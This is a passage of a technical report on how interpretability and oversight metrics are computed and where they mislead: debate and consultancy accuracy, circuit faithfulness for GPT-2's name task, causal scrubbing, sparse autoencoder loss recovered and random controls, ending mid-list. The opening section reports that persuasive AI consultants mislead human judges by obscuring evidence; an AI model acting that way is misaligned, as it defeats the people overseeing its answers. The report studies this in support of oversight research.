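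These experiments can also measure whether people know when to trust the result. In the 2022 experiment, the four assisted participants as a group reached the highest possible confidence on 84 MMLU questions, but got only 81% of them right. In the 2026 study, people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. If higher confidence also goes with higher accuracy on harder questions, a developer could use confidence ratings to decide which judgements to check again.

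Researchers can also rerun the same protocol whenever a better model appears, using similar people and new questions of the same kind, to see whether accuracy rises or falls. This trend is more informative than any single percentage. Judges in consultancy reach a respectable 74% accuracy on story questions, but their accuracy falls as consultants become more persuasive, while accuracy in debate rises as debaters do. Michael and colleagues traced 52% of judges' errors in human consultancies to consultants obscuring the evidence, which should become more common as consultants become more skilled. In human debates, 46% of errors happened because the honest debater missed a useful argument or piece of evidence, which should become less common as debaters improve.

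In his talk, Michael argued for sandwiching on the grounds that if a protocol raises non-experts to expert level, this is evidence that experts using it could get reliable answers beyond their own level. The argument is plausible if the protocol works by exposing errors, because experts could use it in the same way. But it fails if the non-experts succeeded by deferring to a model that happened to be right, and the overall fraction of the gap closed can be the same in both cases.

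## How much of a model's behaviour does a discovered circuit reproduce?

The most studied circuit in a language model completes sentences such as "After Alice and Tom sat down to dinner, Tom passed the salt to". The right answer is "Alice", the name that appears only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called this task indirect object identification (IOI) and worked out how GPT-2 small, an early and fairly small language model, does it.

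"Interpretability in the Wild" traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the parts that copy information from one position in a text to another. Some of these heads detect that a name has occurred twice. Others steer later heads away from the repeated name, and those later heads copy the remaining name to the output. A few heads make the right answer less likely, which may keep the model from being overconfident.

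They scored the circuit by its logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next word before it converts the scores to probabilities, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. In the intact model, the right name's logit exceeded the other name's by an average of 3.56.

They then replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences that contain three different names. This removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps the grammar. The average logit difference fell by 0.46, to 3.10:

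$$\frac{3.10}{3.56} = 87\%$$

The ceiling is the intact model's difference, and the floor is a difference of zero, where the model favours neither name. Later work usually takes the floor from a fully ablated model instead. If full ablation had left a difference of 0.5, the same circuit would have scored 85%.

The 87% also depends on measuring the preference on a logarithmic scale. At their average logit differences, the intact model gives the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one, and the circuit gives it about 22 times. Measured in odds, the circuit recovers 62% of the preference.

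The test also covers less of the model than the percentage might suggest, because the team left the model's other main components, its MLP layers, intact throughout. GPT-2 gives the right name an average probability of only 49%, so much of its prediction concerns words that the logit difference doesn't measure. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* that a small part of a network can reproduce the most likely words in its output, so a measure that compares two likely words may test the easiest part of the behaviour.

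### Completeness and minimality

A faithful circuit can omit much of what the model uses. If a model has two mechanisms for the same job and either is enough, a circuit with only one of them would be 100% faithful. GPT-2 has something like this redundancy. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that normally copy the name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over.

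They therefore added a second criterion, completeness. If one removes the same set of heads *K* from the circuit *C* and from the full model *M*, the two should still perform alike:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \approx 0 \quad \text{for every } K \subseteq C$$

Here *F* is the average logit difference. In the example with two mechanisms, removing the one in the circuit leaves the circuit unable to do the task, while the full model can still do it with the other mechanism. The test therefore shows that the circuit is incomplete.

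There are too many sets of heads to test them all. Random sets and whole groups of similar heads gave small differences, but a search for the worst set found a difference of 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire preference for the right name. The circuit is therefore clearly incomplete, even though it is 87% faithful.

The third criterion, minimality, requires every part of the circuit to matter. Each of the 26 heads passed, though some changed the result by only about 1% of the original logit difference.

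Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that work against the right answer. Its logit difference was within 0.1, or about 3%, of the full model's, so it was more faithful than the 26-head circuit. But it was much easier to prove incomplete, so a researcher who compared the two circuits on faithfulness alone would have chosen the worse explanation.

Redundant parts are hard to find by ablating one part at a time, because removing just one of two redundant parts changes nothing. Researchers can instead start from a run on a corrupted input and restore one part at a time. Restoring either redundant part brings the behaviour back, but this misses parts that work only together. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) combines both methods to tell these cases apart.

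### Six choices in one ablation

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices a researcher must make when ablating a circuit. Seven earlier studies each made a different combination of these choices.

| Choice | Main options | Original IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Layers, heads, neurons or learned features | Heads |
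| What to ablate | Whole parts, connections between them, or entire paths | Whole parts |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, an average, or the value from another input | Average |
| Positions in the text | All, or only those the circuit specifies | Specified |
| Direction | Damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one | Damage |
| Where to intervene | In the circuit or in everything else | Everything else |

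The original team described its circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the scores rose substantially. When they also used the positions specified in the circuit, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit typically favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. This result is hard to dismiss because this version of the test best matches the original hypothesis.

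Ablating at every position lowered the scores, and so did using values from another sentence instead of averages, although the second effect was not statistically significant for connections. Some scores fell below 0%, meaning that the circuit assigned the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. The circuit also did better on sentences that mention the two names in one order than in the other, and its score rose steadily with the number of sentences used to calculate the averages.

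Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before dividing. Computing a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gave substantially higher results. A few sentences scored tens of thousands of percent because the model's logit difference, the denominator, was tiny. For example, if the model's logit difference on a sentence is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%.

Even without the outliers, the middle half of the scores covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases along with the average.

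### The ablation helps define the task

Testing ablations on a model whose circuit is already known might show which one is right. Miller and colleagues tried this with tiny transformers that a program called Tracr compiles directly from code. One of these transformers outputs, at each position in a text, the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x.

The dispute concerns a single connection from the input to an attention head. The head uses this connection only to get each character's position. Position information is the same in every text, so replacing the signal with one from another text changes nothing, and the connection seems unnecessary. Replacing the signal with zeros removes the position information and the model fails, so the connection seems essential.

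An earlier study had defined the correct circuit as the connections needed under zero ablation, but its three search algorithms were based on replacing values with those from other inputs. None fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit to match the replacement method and made all three algorithms work with connections. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

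They conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task." For IOI, zero ablation also tests the mechanism by which GPT-2 decides that a name should come next. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences preserves that decision, so it tests only how the model chooses between the names.

This explains only some of the disagreement between scores. Two percentages can both be correct if they concern different tasks, but the result also changes with the number of sentences averaged, which has nothing to do with what the model is doing.

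### Testing an explanation with causal scrubbing

A circuit shows which parts of a model matter but not what they do. *Causal scrubbing*, a 2022 paper from Redwood Research, describes a way to test claims about both. A researcher first states a hypothesis about what information each part uses. An algorithm then swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the swap should make no difference under that hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the model's loss stays the same. The score places the loss after these swaps on a scale where 0% is the loss of a model with scrambled activations and 100% is the loss of the intact model.

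*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies the method to a two-layer model. Induction heads help a model continue repeated text. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early on and "Ada" appears again later, an induction head at the second "Ada" copies the word that followed the first. It compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, then copies a value from the positions that match best.

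In the standard account of induction heads, their queries and values come directly from the words, and their keys come from a first-layer head that records at each position which word came before it. Scrambling the induction heads' outputs raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and the percentages below are shares of that 0.053 gap. The last column is the product of the separate results for queries, keys and values, and isn't from the study.

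| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 36% |
| Add the average effect of other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 63% |
| Let queries and keys use the last three words | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 77% |
| Leave four first-layer heads unaltered | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 92% |
| Simplify three of those heads | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 86% |

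The final hypothesis scored lower than the previous one, but the researchers preferred it because it makes more specific claims about what the first layer does. A hypothesis that allows no swaps at all would score 100% and explain nothing, so a score means little unless we also know how specific the hypothesis is.

The products match the combined results to within about a percentage point. These are five tests on one small model, but if the pattern held for larger explanations, ten parts that each recovered 90% would together recover only 35%.

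Redwood's other example was a small model that checks whether a string of brackets is balanced. Its loss was 0.0003 when intact and 4.30 when the researchers shuffled its outputs. They first proposed that two heads check for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets while a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. This explanation recovered 88% of the gap between the two losses, but that score did not show that the explanation was incomplete. Adding that the first two heads also check whether the string starts with an opening bracket raised the figure to 93%.

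When they specified in more detail how the heads do these checks, the result fell to 72%, with a loss of 1.22. A model that ignores the brackets and always gives a 26% chance that they balance, which is the true proportion, would do better. Its loss would be 0.57, so it would recover 87%.

The researchers acknowledged this and replied that the scrubbed model remains very confident, so it is penalised heavily for each mistake. Its accuracy supports their reply. The scrubbed model was right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced" and 61% for shuffled outputs. Measured by accuracy, the explanation recovers 54% of the gap and the constant answer recovers 33%.

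A higher score could also be spurious. One of the more specific hypotheses about the third head recovered 84%, compared with 77% for a looser one. The researchers didn't count this as progress. They attributed the gain to the extra swaps, which diluted evidence that their hypothesis had wrongly ignored. They suggested letting an adversary choose among the swaps a hypothesis permits.

### Comparing methods under fixed rules

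Miller and colleagues accept that faithfulness is a matter of degree, because every explanation is an approximation. A defender of the metric could go further and argue that the absolute percentage doesn't matter, because the scores can still show which circuits are better if everyone uses the same model, inputs and ablation.

*MIB* was designed for this use. It fixes the inputs that supply the replacement values, keeps a private test set, and measures faithfulness *f* at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of a model's connections to all of them. It then combines the results in two ways:

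$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Here *k* is the share of the model's connections that the circuit *C_k* includes. CPR is higher for circuits that do the task better, even if they outperform the full model. CMD measures the distance from the full model in either direction, so zero is best and a circuit at 120% scores the same as one at 80%.

On the IOI task with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, randomly chosen circuits had a CMD of 0.74, while those found by the best methods had a CMD of 0.01. On hard science questions, the figures were 0.74 and 0.18. Differences this large are informative even if one doubts the absolute scale. The rules also let other researchers build on the results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compares a new method's scores directly with those in the MIB paper, and the competition described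 in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) used the same two metrics.

Fixed rules still favour some methods. Methods did best on MIB when they searched for circuits with the same kind of ablation that MIB uses for scoring, as its developers expected. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for finding parts that strongly oppose the right answer. These parts have large effects, so they enter the circuit early and lower its faithfulness until the parts that balance them are added.

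CMD also gives little weight to small circuits, which are the ones people can hope to understand. Circuits with up to 3% of the connections make up 3% of the range of sizes that CMD integrates over. A method whose circuits recovered nothing below that size and everything above it would have a CMD of 0.03, close to the best scores on the benchmark.

MIB also tests whether methods rank the true connections above the others in a model trained to have a known IOI circuit. Measuring each connection's effect exactly, one at a time, gave the best CMD on GPT-2, at 0.02. On the known circuit, the same method scored 0.28, where 1 is perfect and random rankings scored 0.44. MIB suggests that the method may have had too few examples, but the result shows that a low CMD on one model doesn't guarantee that a method finds the right parts in another.

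Changing the prompts can affect a circuit's score as much as changing the method. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports circuits with 5% of GPT-2's connections for seven variants of the IOI task. One common search method produced circuits that scored between −85% and 40% on the variant they came from. On the plain two-person sentences, the circuit found on those sentences scored 7%, while the circuit found on sentences with added filler scored 33%. MIB reports a CMD of 0.03 for a version of the same search method on its own IOI prompts, which would be almost impossible if the circuits found there scored this badly with 5% of the connections.

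So the defence holds for comparing methods on a given benchmark, but it doesn't support the claim that researchers understand 87% of how GPT-2 does the IOI task.

### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, builds a separate circuit for each prompt. It replaces a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, which is trained to do the same work with a small number of active features that people can often interpret. An 18-layer model with this substitute chose the same next word as the original model on 50% of the test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with over 80% confidence.

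To study a single prompt, the team copies the original model's attention patterns and adds error terms that make up for whatever the substitute gets wrong. The output then matches exactly, so a comparison of outputs would always give 100%. They measure instead how much of the resulting graph depends on the error terms. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to the graph's parts, weighted by importance, that doesn't come from errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that one can trace all the way back to the words of the prompt. (This use of "completeness" has little to do with Wang and colleagues' criterion.)

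On one example prompt, the graph made with a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. A graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement scores differ more because errors compound along a path. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. If each step keeps 80% of the influence with the cross-layer transcoder and 78% with separate ones, paths of those lengths keep about 60% and 40%.

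People can't read graphs with thousands of parts, so the team prunes them, and pruning lowers the scores. For another prompt, completeness was 0.87 for a graph with 236 parts, 0.70 for one with 55 and 0.58 for one with 27.

Neither score falls when a graph omits why the model attends to particular tokens, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. For example, if a text mentions Aunt Sally and "Aunt" appears again later, the graph traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it, which is the interesting part. Ameisen and colleagues say this omission makes their graphs essentially useless in many cases.

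They also checked whether changing a feature has the same effects in the substitute as in the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

### Small circuits in sparse models

Another approach is to hold performance fixed and measure how small the circuit can be. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small OpenAI models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

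The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. The circuit that decides whether a string should end in a single or double quotation mark had 12 parts and 9 connections. Deleting a circuit's parts severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability.

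Gao and colleagues warn that their ablation method "is not a perfect measure of faithfulness." A 2026 replication by Jacob Drori, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, shows that the search can go badly wrong. Drori changed a pronoun task so that the "right" next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but the search found a circuit that followed it with over 95% accuracy. That circuit had about 30 parts, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task.

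In another test, Drori searched for circuits using sentences that mention a man and a woman, where the correct pronoun refers to the person mentioned first. A circuit can get these right by tracking that person's gender or by picking the opposite of the second person's. Only the first rule works on sentences with two people of the same gender, and the full model was right on 81% of those. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 of the circuits reached the target loss. Many of them gave the right answer almost no probability on the same-gender sentences, so they used a rule that the model doesn't rely on.

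Drori used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that replacing activations with their averages, as Gao and colleagues did, would have been more faithful. The results therefore don't refute the original circuits, but they show that a search for small circuits with low loss can build a mechanism out of a model's parts instead of finding the one the model uses. A commenter on the post proposed ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets of the parts outside the circuit, so that the search can't rely on ablations that happen to cancel out.

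Another measure for sparse models is the percentage of weights that researchers can explain. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have their own explanations, far more than in ordinary models. This percentage should exclude weights that are zero. If only one weight in a thousand is nonzero, counting every zero as explained would give a figure of 99.9% even if researchers had explained none of the nonzero weights.

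Researchers can also test a circuit by using it to predict the full model's mistakes. Wang and colleagues reasoned that GPT-2 relies on detecting which name is repeated, so they added a sentence that repeats the other name too. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such examples without the circuit.

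Gao and colleagues found that their circuit for closing nested lists averages a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. They predicted that a long enough list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The full model did fail in this way, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

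## How much of a model do sparse autoencoder reconstructions preserve?

A circuit is easier to understand if its parts have recognisable meanings. Single neurons often don't, because they may respond to several unrelated concepts. A common hypothesis is that a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of its activations, and that it represents many more concepts than it has neurons, with only a few concepts active at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to find those directions by reconstructing the activations at one point in a network from a small number of learned features.

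Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, write the reconstruction of an activation vector *x* as

$$\hat{x} = x_0 + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here *d_i* is the direction of feature *i*, *f_i(x)* is how strongly the feature is active, and *x*₀ is a fixed offset. An encoder computes the strengths from *x* and sets most of them to zero, and a decoder adds up the directions, weighted by strength. Training reduces the squared difference between *x* and its reconstruction. The older method keeps most features inactive by penalising their strengths, which makes the SAE underestimate those strengths. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) instead keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

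Even a perfect reconstruction can be uninformative. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with infinitely many features could give every possible activation its own feature. It would then reconstruct every activation exactly, with only one feature active at a time.

### Three runs of the same model

Loss recovered measures how well the network still predicts text when it has to work from the reconstructions. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes the three runs it takes, all on the same text:

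1. Run the intact model and record its prediction loss, *L*_intact.
2. Replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions and record the loss, *L*_SAE.
3. Replace the same activations with zeros and record the loss, *L*_zero.

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

The floor is the zero-ablated model and the ceiling is the intact one.

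Papers often report variance explained as well, which compares the activations themselves:

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

The fraction of variance explained is another gap-closed fraction. Its floor is the error from always guessing the average activation, *x̄*, and its ceiling is zero error. It doesn't measure how the rest of the network uses the activations. For example, a direction with 1% of the variance might determine which language the model writes in. An SAE that drops only this direction explains 99% of the variance but could make the model's predictions much worse. Another SAE might lose 20% of the variance in directions that don't affect later layers, without increasing the loss.

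### How 98.2% can mean a tenth of the compute

The OpenAI team trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens, taken five-sixths of the way through the network. Its loss recovered was 98.2%, which the paper gives only in a footnote, "for completeness". The main text reports a less favorable result, that GPT-4's loss with the reconstructions in place matched that of a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

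A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can recover about 98% of the loss and still degrade a model as much as a tenfold cut in training compute would. Suppose loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, which is close to what OpenAI researchers estimated for language models in 2020. A tenth of the compute then multiplies the loss by 10^0.05, or about 1.122, so a loss of 2.0 becomes about 2.24. If the SAE raises the loss by the same 0.24 and zero ablation raises it to 12, the gap is 10 points and loss recovered is 97.6%.

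| Share of compute | Loss | Loss recovered, floor of 12 | Loss recovered, floor of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.00 | 100% | 100% |
| A tenth | 2.24 | 97.6% | 95.1% |
| A hundredth | 2.52 | 94.8% | 89.6% |
| A thousandth | 2.83 | 91.7% | 83.5% |
| A millionth | 3.99 | 80.1% | 60.2% |

These numbers are illustrative, not GPT-4's real losses, but they show why Gao and colleagues distrust the zero-ablation floor. The activations they studied come from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, so setting them to zero erases nearly everything the model has computed by that point. A loss of 12 is worse than guessing at random, since a model that gave 100,000 possible tokens equal probability would have a loss of 11.5. Because the floor is so bad, even very poor language models score above 80%.

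The compute comparison has weaknesses too. It depends on a scaling law, and because loss falls slowly with compute, it makes small increases in loss look dramatic. In the example, the rise of 0.24 means that the model gives the actual next token about 22% less probability, on a geometric average. That is a noticeable loss of quality, but "a tenth of the compute" sounds much worse. Two models with the same loss can also differ in what they can do, so the comparison doesn't show that GPT-4 with an SAE inserted behaves like a smaller model.

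### Other floors, or none

As with circuits, researchers can replace activations with an average instead of zeros. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this because zeros push a network into states it doesn't normally enter, which exaggerates the effect of the ablation. *SharedSAE* (2026) also uses an average, so a score of zero means the reconstruction does no better than the mean activation.

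Zero ablation is still common. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026), *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) and *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) all use it as the baseline for loss recovered. This does little harm when the goal is to rank SAEs at the same point in the same model. The share of the gap that an SAE fails to recover is its added loss divided by the size of the gap, so changing the baseline multiplies every SAE's unrecovered share by the same factor and doesn't change their order.

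Comparisons between different points in a model are less reliable. Zeroing the output of a single MLP layer may raise the loss only from 2.0 to 2.3, because the residual stream still carries the outputs of the other layers. An SAE for that layer that adds 0.03 to the loss then recovers 90%, while the SAE in the earlier example recovered 97.6% despite adding eight times as much to the loss.

Some papers also report an SAE's loss recovered as a percentage of another SAE's loss recovered. Mendoza-Smith compresses an SAE's decoder and reports that it keeps 84% of the ordinary SAE's loss recovered with 293 times fewer learned decoder values. If the ordinary SAE recovered 98%, the compressed one would recover about 82%, which would put it near the bottom row of the table above.

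The simplest alternative is to report the intact loss and the increase in loss. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for nine models, with standard SAEs and with a "bypass" version that removes the activations' main direction of variation before the SAE and restores it afterwards. The last two columns below are this report's own calculations, which assume a zero-ablation loss of 12 and the same scaling law as before.

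| Model | Intact loss | Added loss | Loss recovered | Equivalent share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.96 | 0.081 | 99.0% | 67% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 0.238 | 97.4% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.73 | 0.089 | 99.0% | 52% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.51 | 0.115 | 98.8% | 41% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, bypass | 2.51 | 0.065 | 99.3% | 60% |

For Qwen, the bypass removed 44% of the added loss, a large improvement that would raise loss recovered by only half a percentage point.

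### What the reconstructions miss

If SAEs only missed features that are too rare to have been learned yet, larger SAEs would eventually close the gap. The scaling results for GPT-4 suggest that this won't happen. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the share of variance that an SAE leaves unexplained. One term shrinks as the number of features grows, and the other depends only on *k*, the number of features active at once:

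$$\text{irreducible part} = e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085 \ln k}$$

With 128 active features, the formula gives a minimum of about 18% of the variance unexplained, no matter how many features the SAE has in total. For an SAE with 16 million features, the full formula gives about 23% unexplained, so most of that variance would remain unexplained in a larger SAE with the same number of active features.

Researchers call the part of a model's activations that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails to reconstruct "dark matter". *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that, in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, a linear function of the original activation predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in the size of this error and 15% to 72% of the variation in the error vector itself. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

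They then split the error into the part that a linear function can predict and the rest, which they call nonlinear error. In the middle layers, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as SAEs grew with the number of active features held fixed. An SAE trained only on the nonlinear error reconstructed its target less accurately than one trained on the linear part, and its features were harder to interpret. This suggests that nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered features, although it doesn't establish what the error is made of.

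Each part of the error, including the nonlinear part, raised the model's loss in proportion to its size, so nonlinear error isn't harmless noise. It is less clear whether SAE errors are unusually harmful. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that they raise the loss more than random changes of the same size. According to Engels and colleagues, two follow-up studies found that this effect disappears if the random change points along the difference between two real activations.

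### Does a higher percentage mean a better SAE?

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) tested over 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures. These include loss recovered, how well single features match known concepts, and how well a fact can be edited without disturbing others. The paper describes the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity as "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an SAE.

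Their main evidence is that Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow concepts together, did slightly worse than the leading designs on loss recovered but best on five of the eight measures at typical sparsities. Similarly, increasing the number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000 generally improved loss recovered but worsened feature absorption for most designs. Absorption occurs when, for example, a feature for words starting with S activates on 95% of such words but misses an arbitrary 5%, because more specific features activate on those instead.

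Chanin (2026), a contributor to SAEBench, has since questioned some of its other measures. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, he found that scores on two of them, which test whether removing a few features removes one concept and leaves others intact, can get worse as an SAE trains. He advises against using either. He also compared four closely related SAE designs, each trained three times, on 34 scores. Only seven scores differed between the designs by more than chance would explain, and four of those seven measure reconstruction.

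This weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs but doesn't overturn it, since they also led on measures that Chanin didn't reject. It also helps explain why researchers keep going back to fidelity, which is steadier than their other measures, though it may not measure the right thing.

*Line of Sight* (2025) reports on SAEs for a model that answers questions about images. Their loss recovered was fairly competitive with that of SAEs for language-only models. But when the researchers inserted an SAE at every token position, the model failed to respond coherently and its accuracy on multiple-choice questions dropped to near chance. They suspect that the questions were too unlike the captions and simple instructions in the SAE's training data. If so, loss recovered was accurate for text like the training data but a poor guide to how well the SAE would work on other inputs.

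### Random controls

An SAE can explain most of the variance in a model's activations without finding most of the features that produced them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) first tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, of which about 20 were active at a time. In the more realistic of two versions, where some features were much more common than others, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them found only 7% to 9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth found 43%.

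Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so they trained SAEs with some parts fixed at random values. In one version, the feature directions were random. In another, the encoder was random, which fixes what activates each feature, except for its threshold. A milder version let the directions move a limited distance from their random starting points. The table shows results for one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single feature to detect a concept such as sentiment. Guessing scores 0.50.

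| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On probing, the SAE with random directions achieved 87% of the trained SAE's gain over guessing. The versions with a random encoder or random directions were also only modestly worse on prediction loss. High scores on these measures are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the concepts a model uses.

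Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say the controls match trained SAEs. The trained SAE did significantly better on variance explained in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 and on causal editing in 20. The control that came closest is also the least random. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions, but training could still give a unit vector a component of up to 0.6 perpendicular to the original. The team calls the work a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on the method.

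Another control keeps the SAE and randomises the network. Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAEs find apparently interpretable features even in transformers with random weights.

In *SAE-Audit* (2026), by contrast, SAE features predicted properties of clinical trials better than an equal number of random directions. That control is easier to beat than the one Korznikov and colleagues used, because it had no training, whereas they trained every part they hadn't frozen. Other papers are starting to use the stricter control. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), for instance, includes SAEs with frozen random directions as a routine check.

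A control like this could also serve as the floor. The trained SAE in the table closes 85% of the gap to a perfect reconstruction when the floor is the average activation, but 66% when the floor is the SAE with random directions. The 66% figure is closer to what learning the directions contributed.

### Tests on practical tasks

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They reasoned that if SAEs find a model's real concepts, a classifier built on a few SAE features should generalise well to unfamiliar data. They tested this by training classifiers to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that weren't in the training data.

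A linear probe on the raw activations scored above 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. A score of 1 would mean that it ranked every harmful prompt above every harmless one. The best single SAE features did worse. Combining several features gave near-perfect results on familiar prompts but transferred less well to unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

The DeepMind team trained probes on SAE reconstructions to measure how much information was lost. With the original SAEs, probe performance dropped by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The second drop is about 27 times as large, and an average over ordinary text could easily obscure it.

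SAEs did help the team check its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless set contained questions. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, had also used simpler methods to find such flaws. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they add that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks people care about, and that they had repeatedly seen promising SAE results disappear once they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

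The DeepMind team deprioritised basic SAE research and advised others to spend much less effort on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher and co-author of SAEBench, objected to part of the reasoning. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not produce classifiers that generalise better than linear probes, so the experiment doesn't test how complete or clean the decomposition is. He thinks a better test is to have people use their understanding of the features to choose which ones a classifier may rely on. This can remove a misleading cue, such as gender in a profession classifier, without any data that separates the cue from the real signal.

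The DeepMind researchers had already conceded some of this, writing that they were no longer sure even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. One of them replied to Marks that they had based the decision on several failed applications and known defects of SAEs, as well as this experiment. Marks acknowledged that people who had hoped for an exhaustive and highly accurate account of a model's computation had good reason to be disappointed. He had never counted on one, because he thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, a vague and approximate version should be useful already.

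If he is right, raising loss recovered from 98% to 99% matters less than finding a task on which the features beat a good baseline. DeepMind's interpretability team has moved in that direction. Its leader, Nanda (2025), argues in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* for judging such research by objective proxy tasks connected to concrete safety goals instead of pursuing a complete understanding of a model.

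## What can these numbers say where the right answers are unknown?

Researchers can compute loss recovered for any model they can run, because the calculation needs only the model and some text. Performance gap recovered (PGR) needs correct answers at almost every stage. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, they enter in five places:

1. The small model trains on correct labels before it supervises anything.
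2. The ceiling model trains on correct labels.
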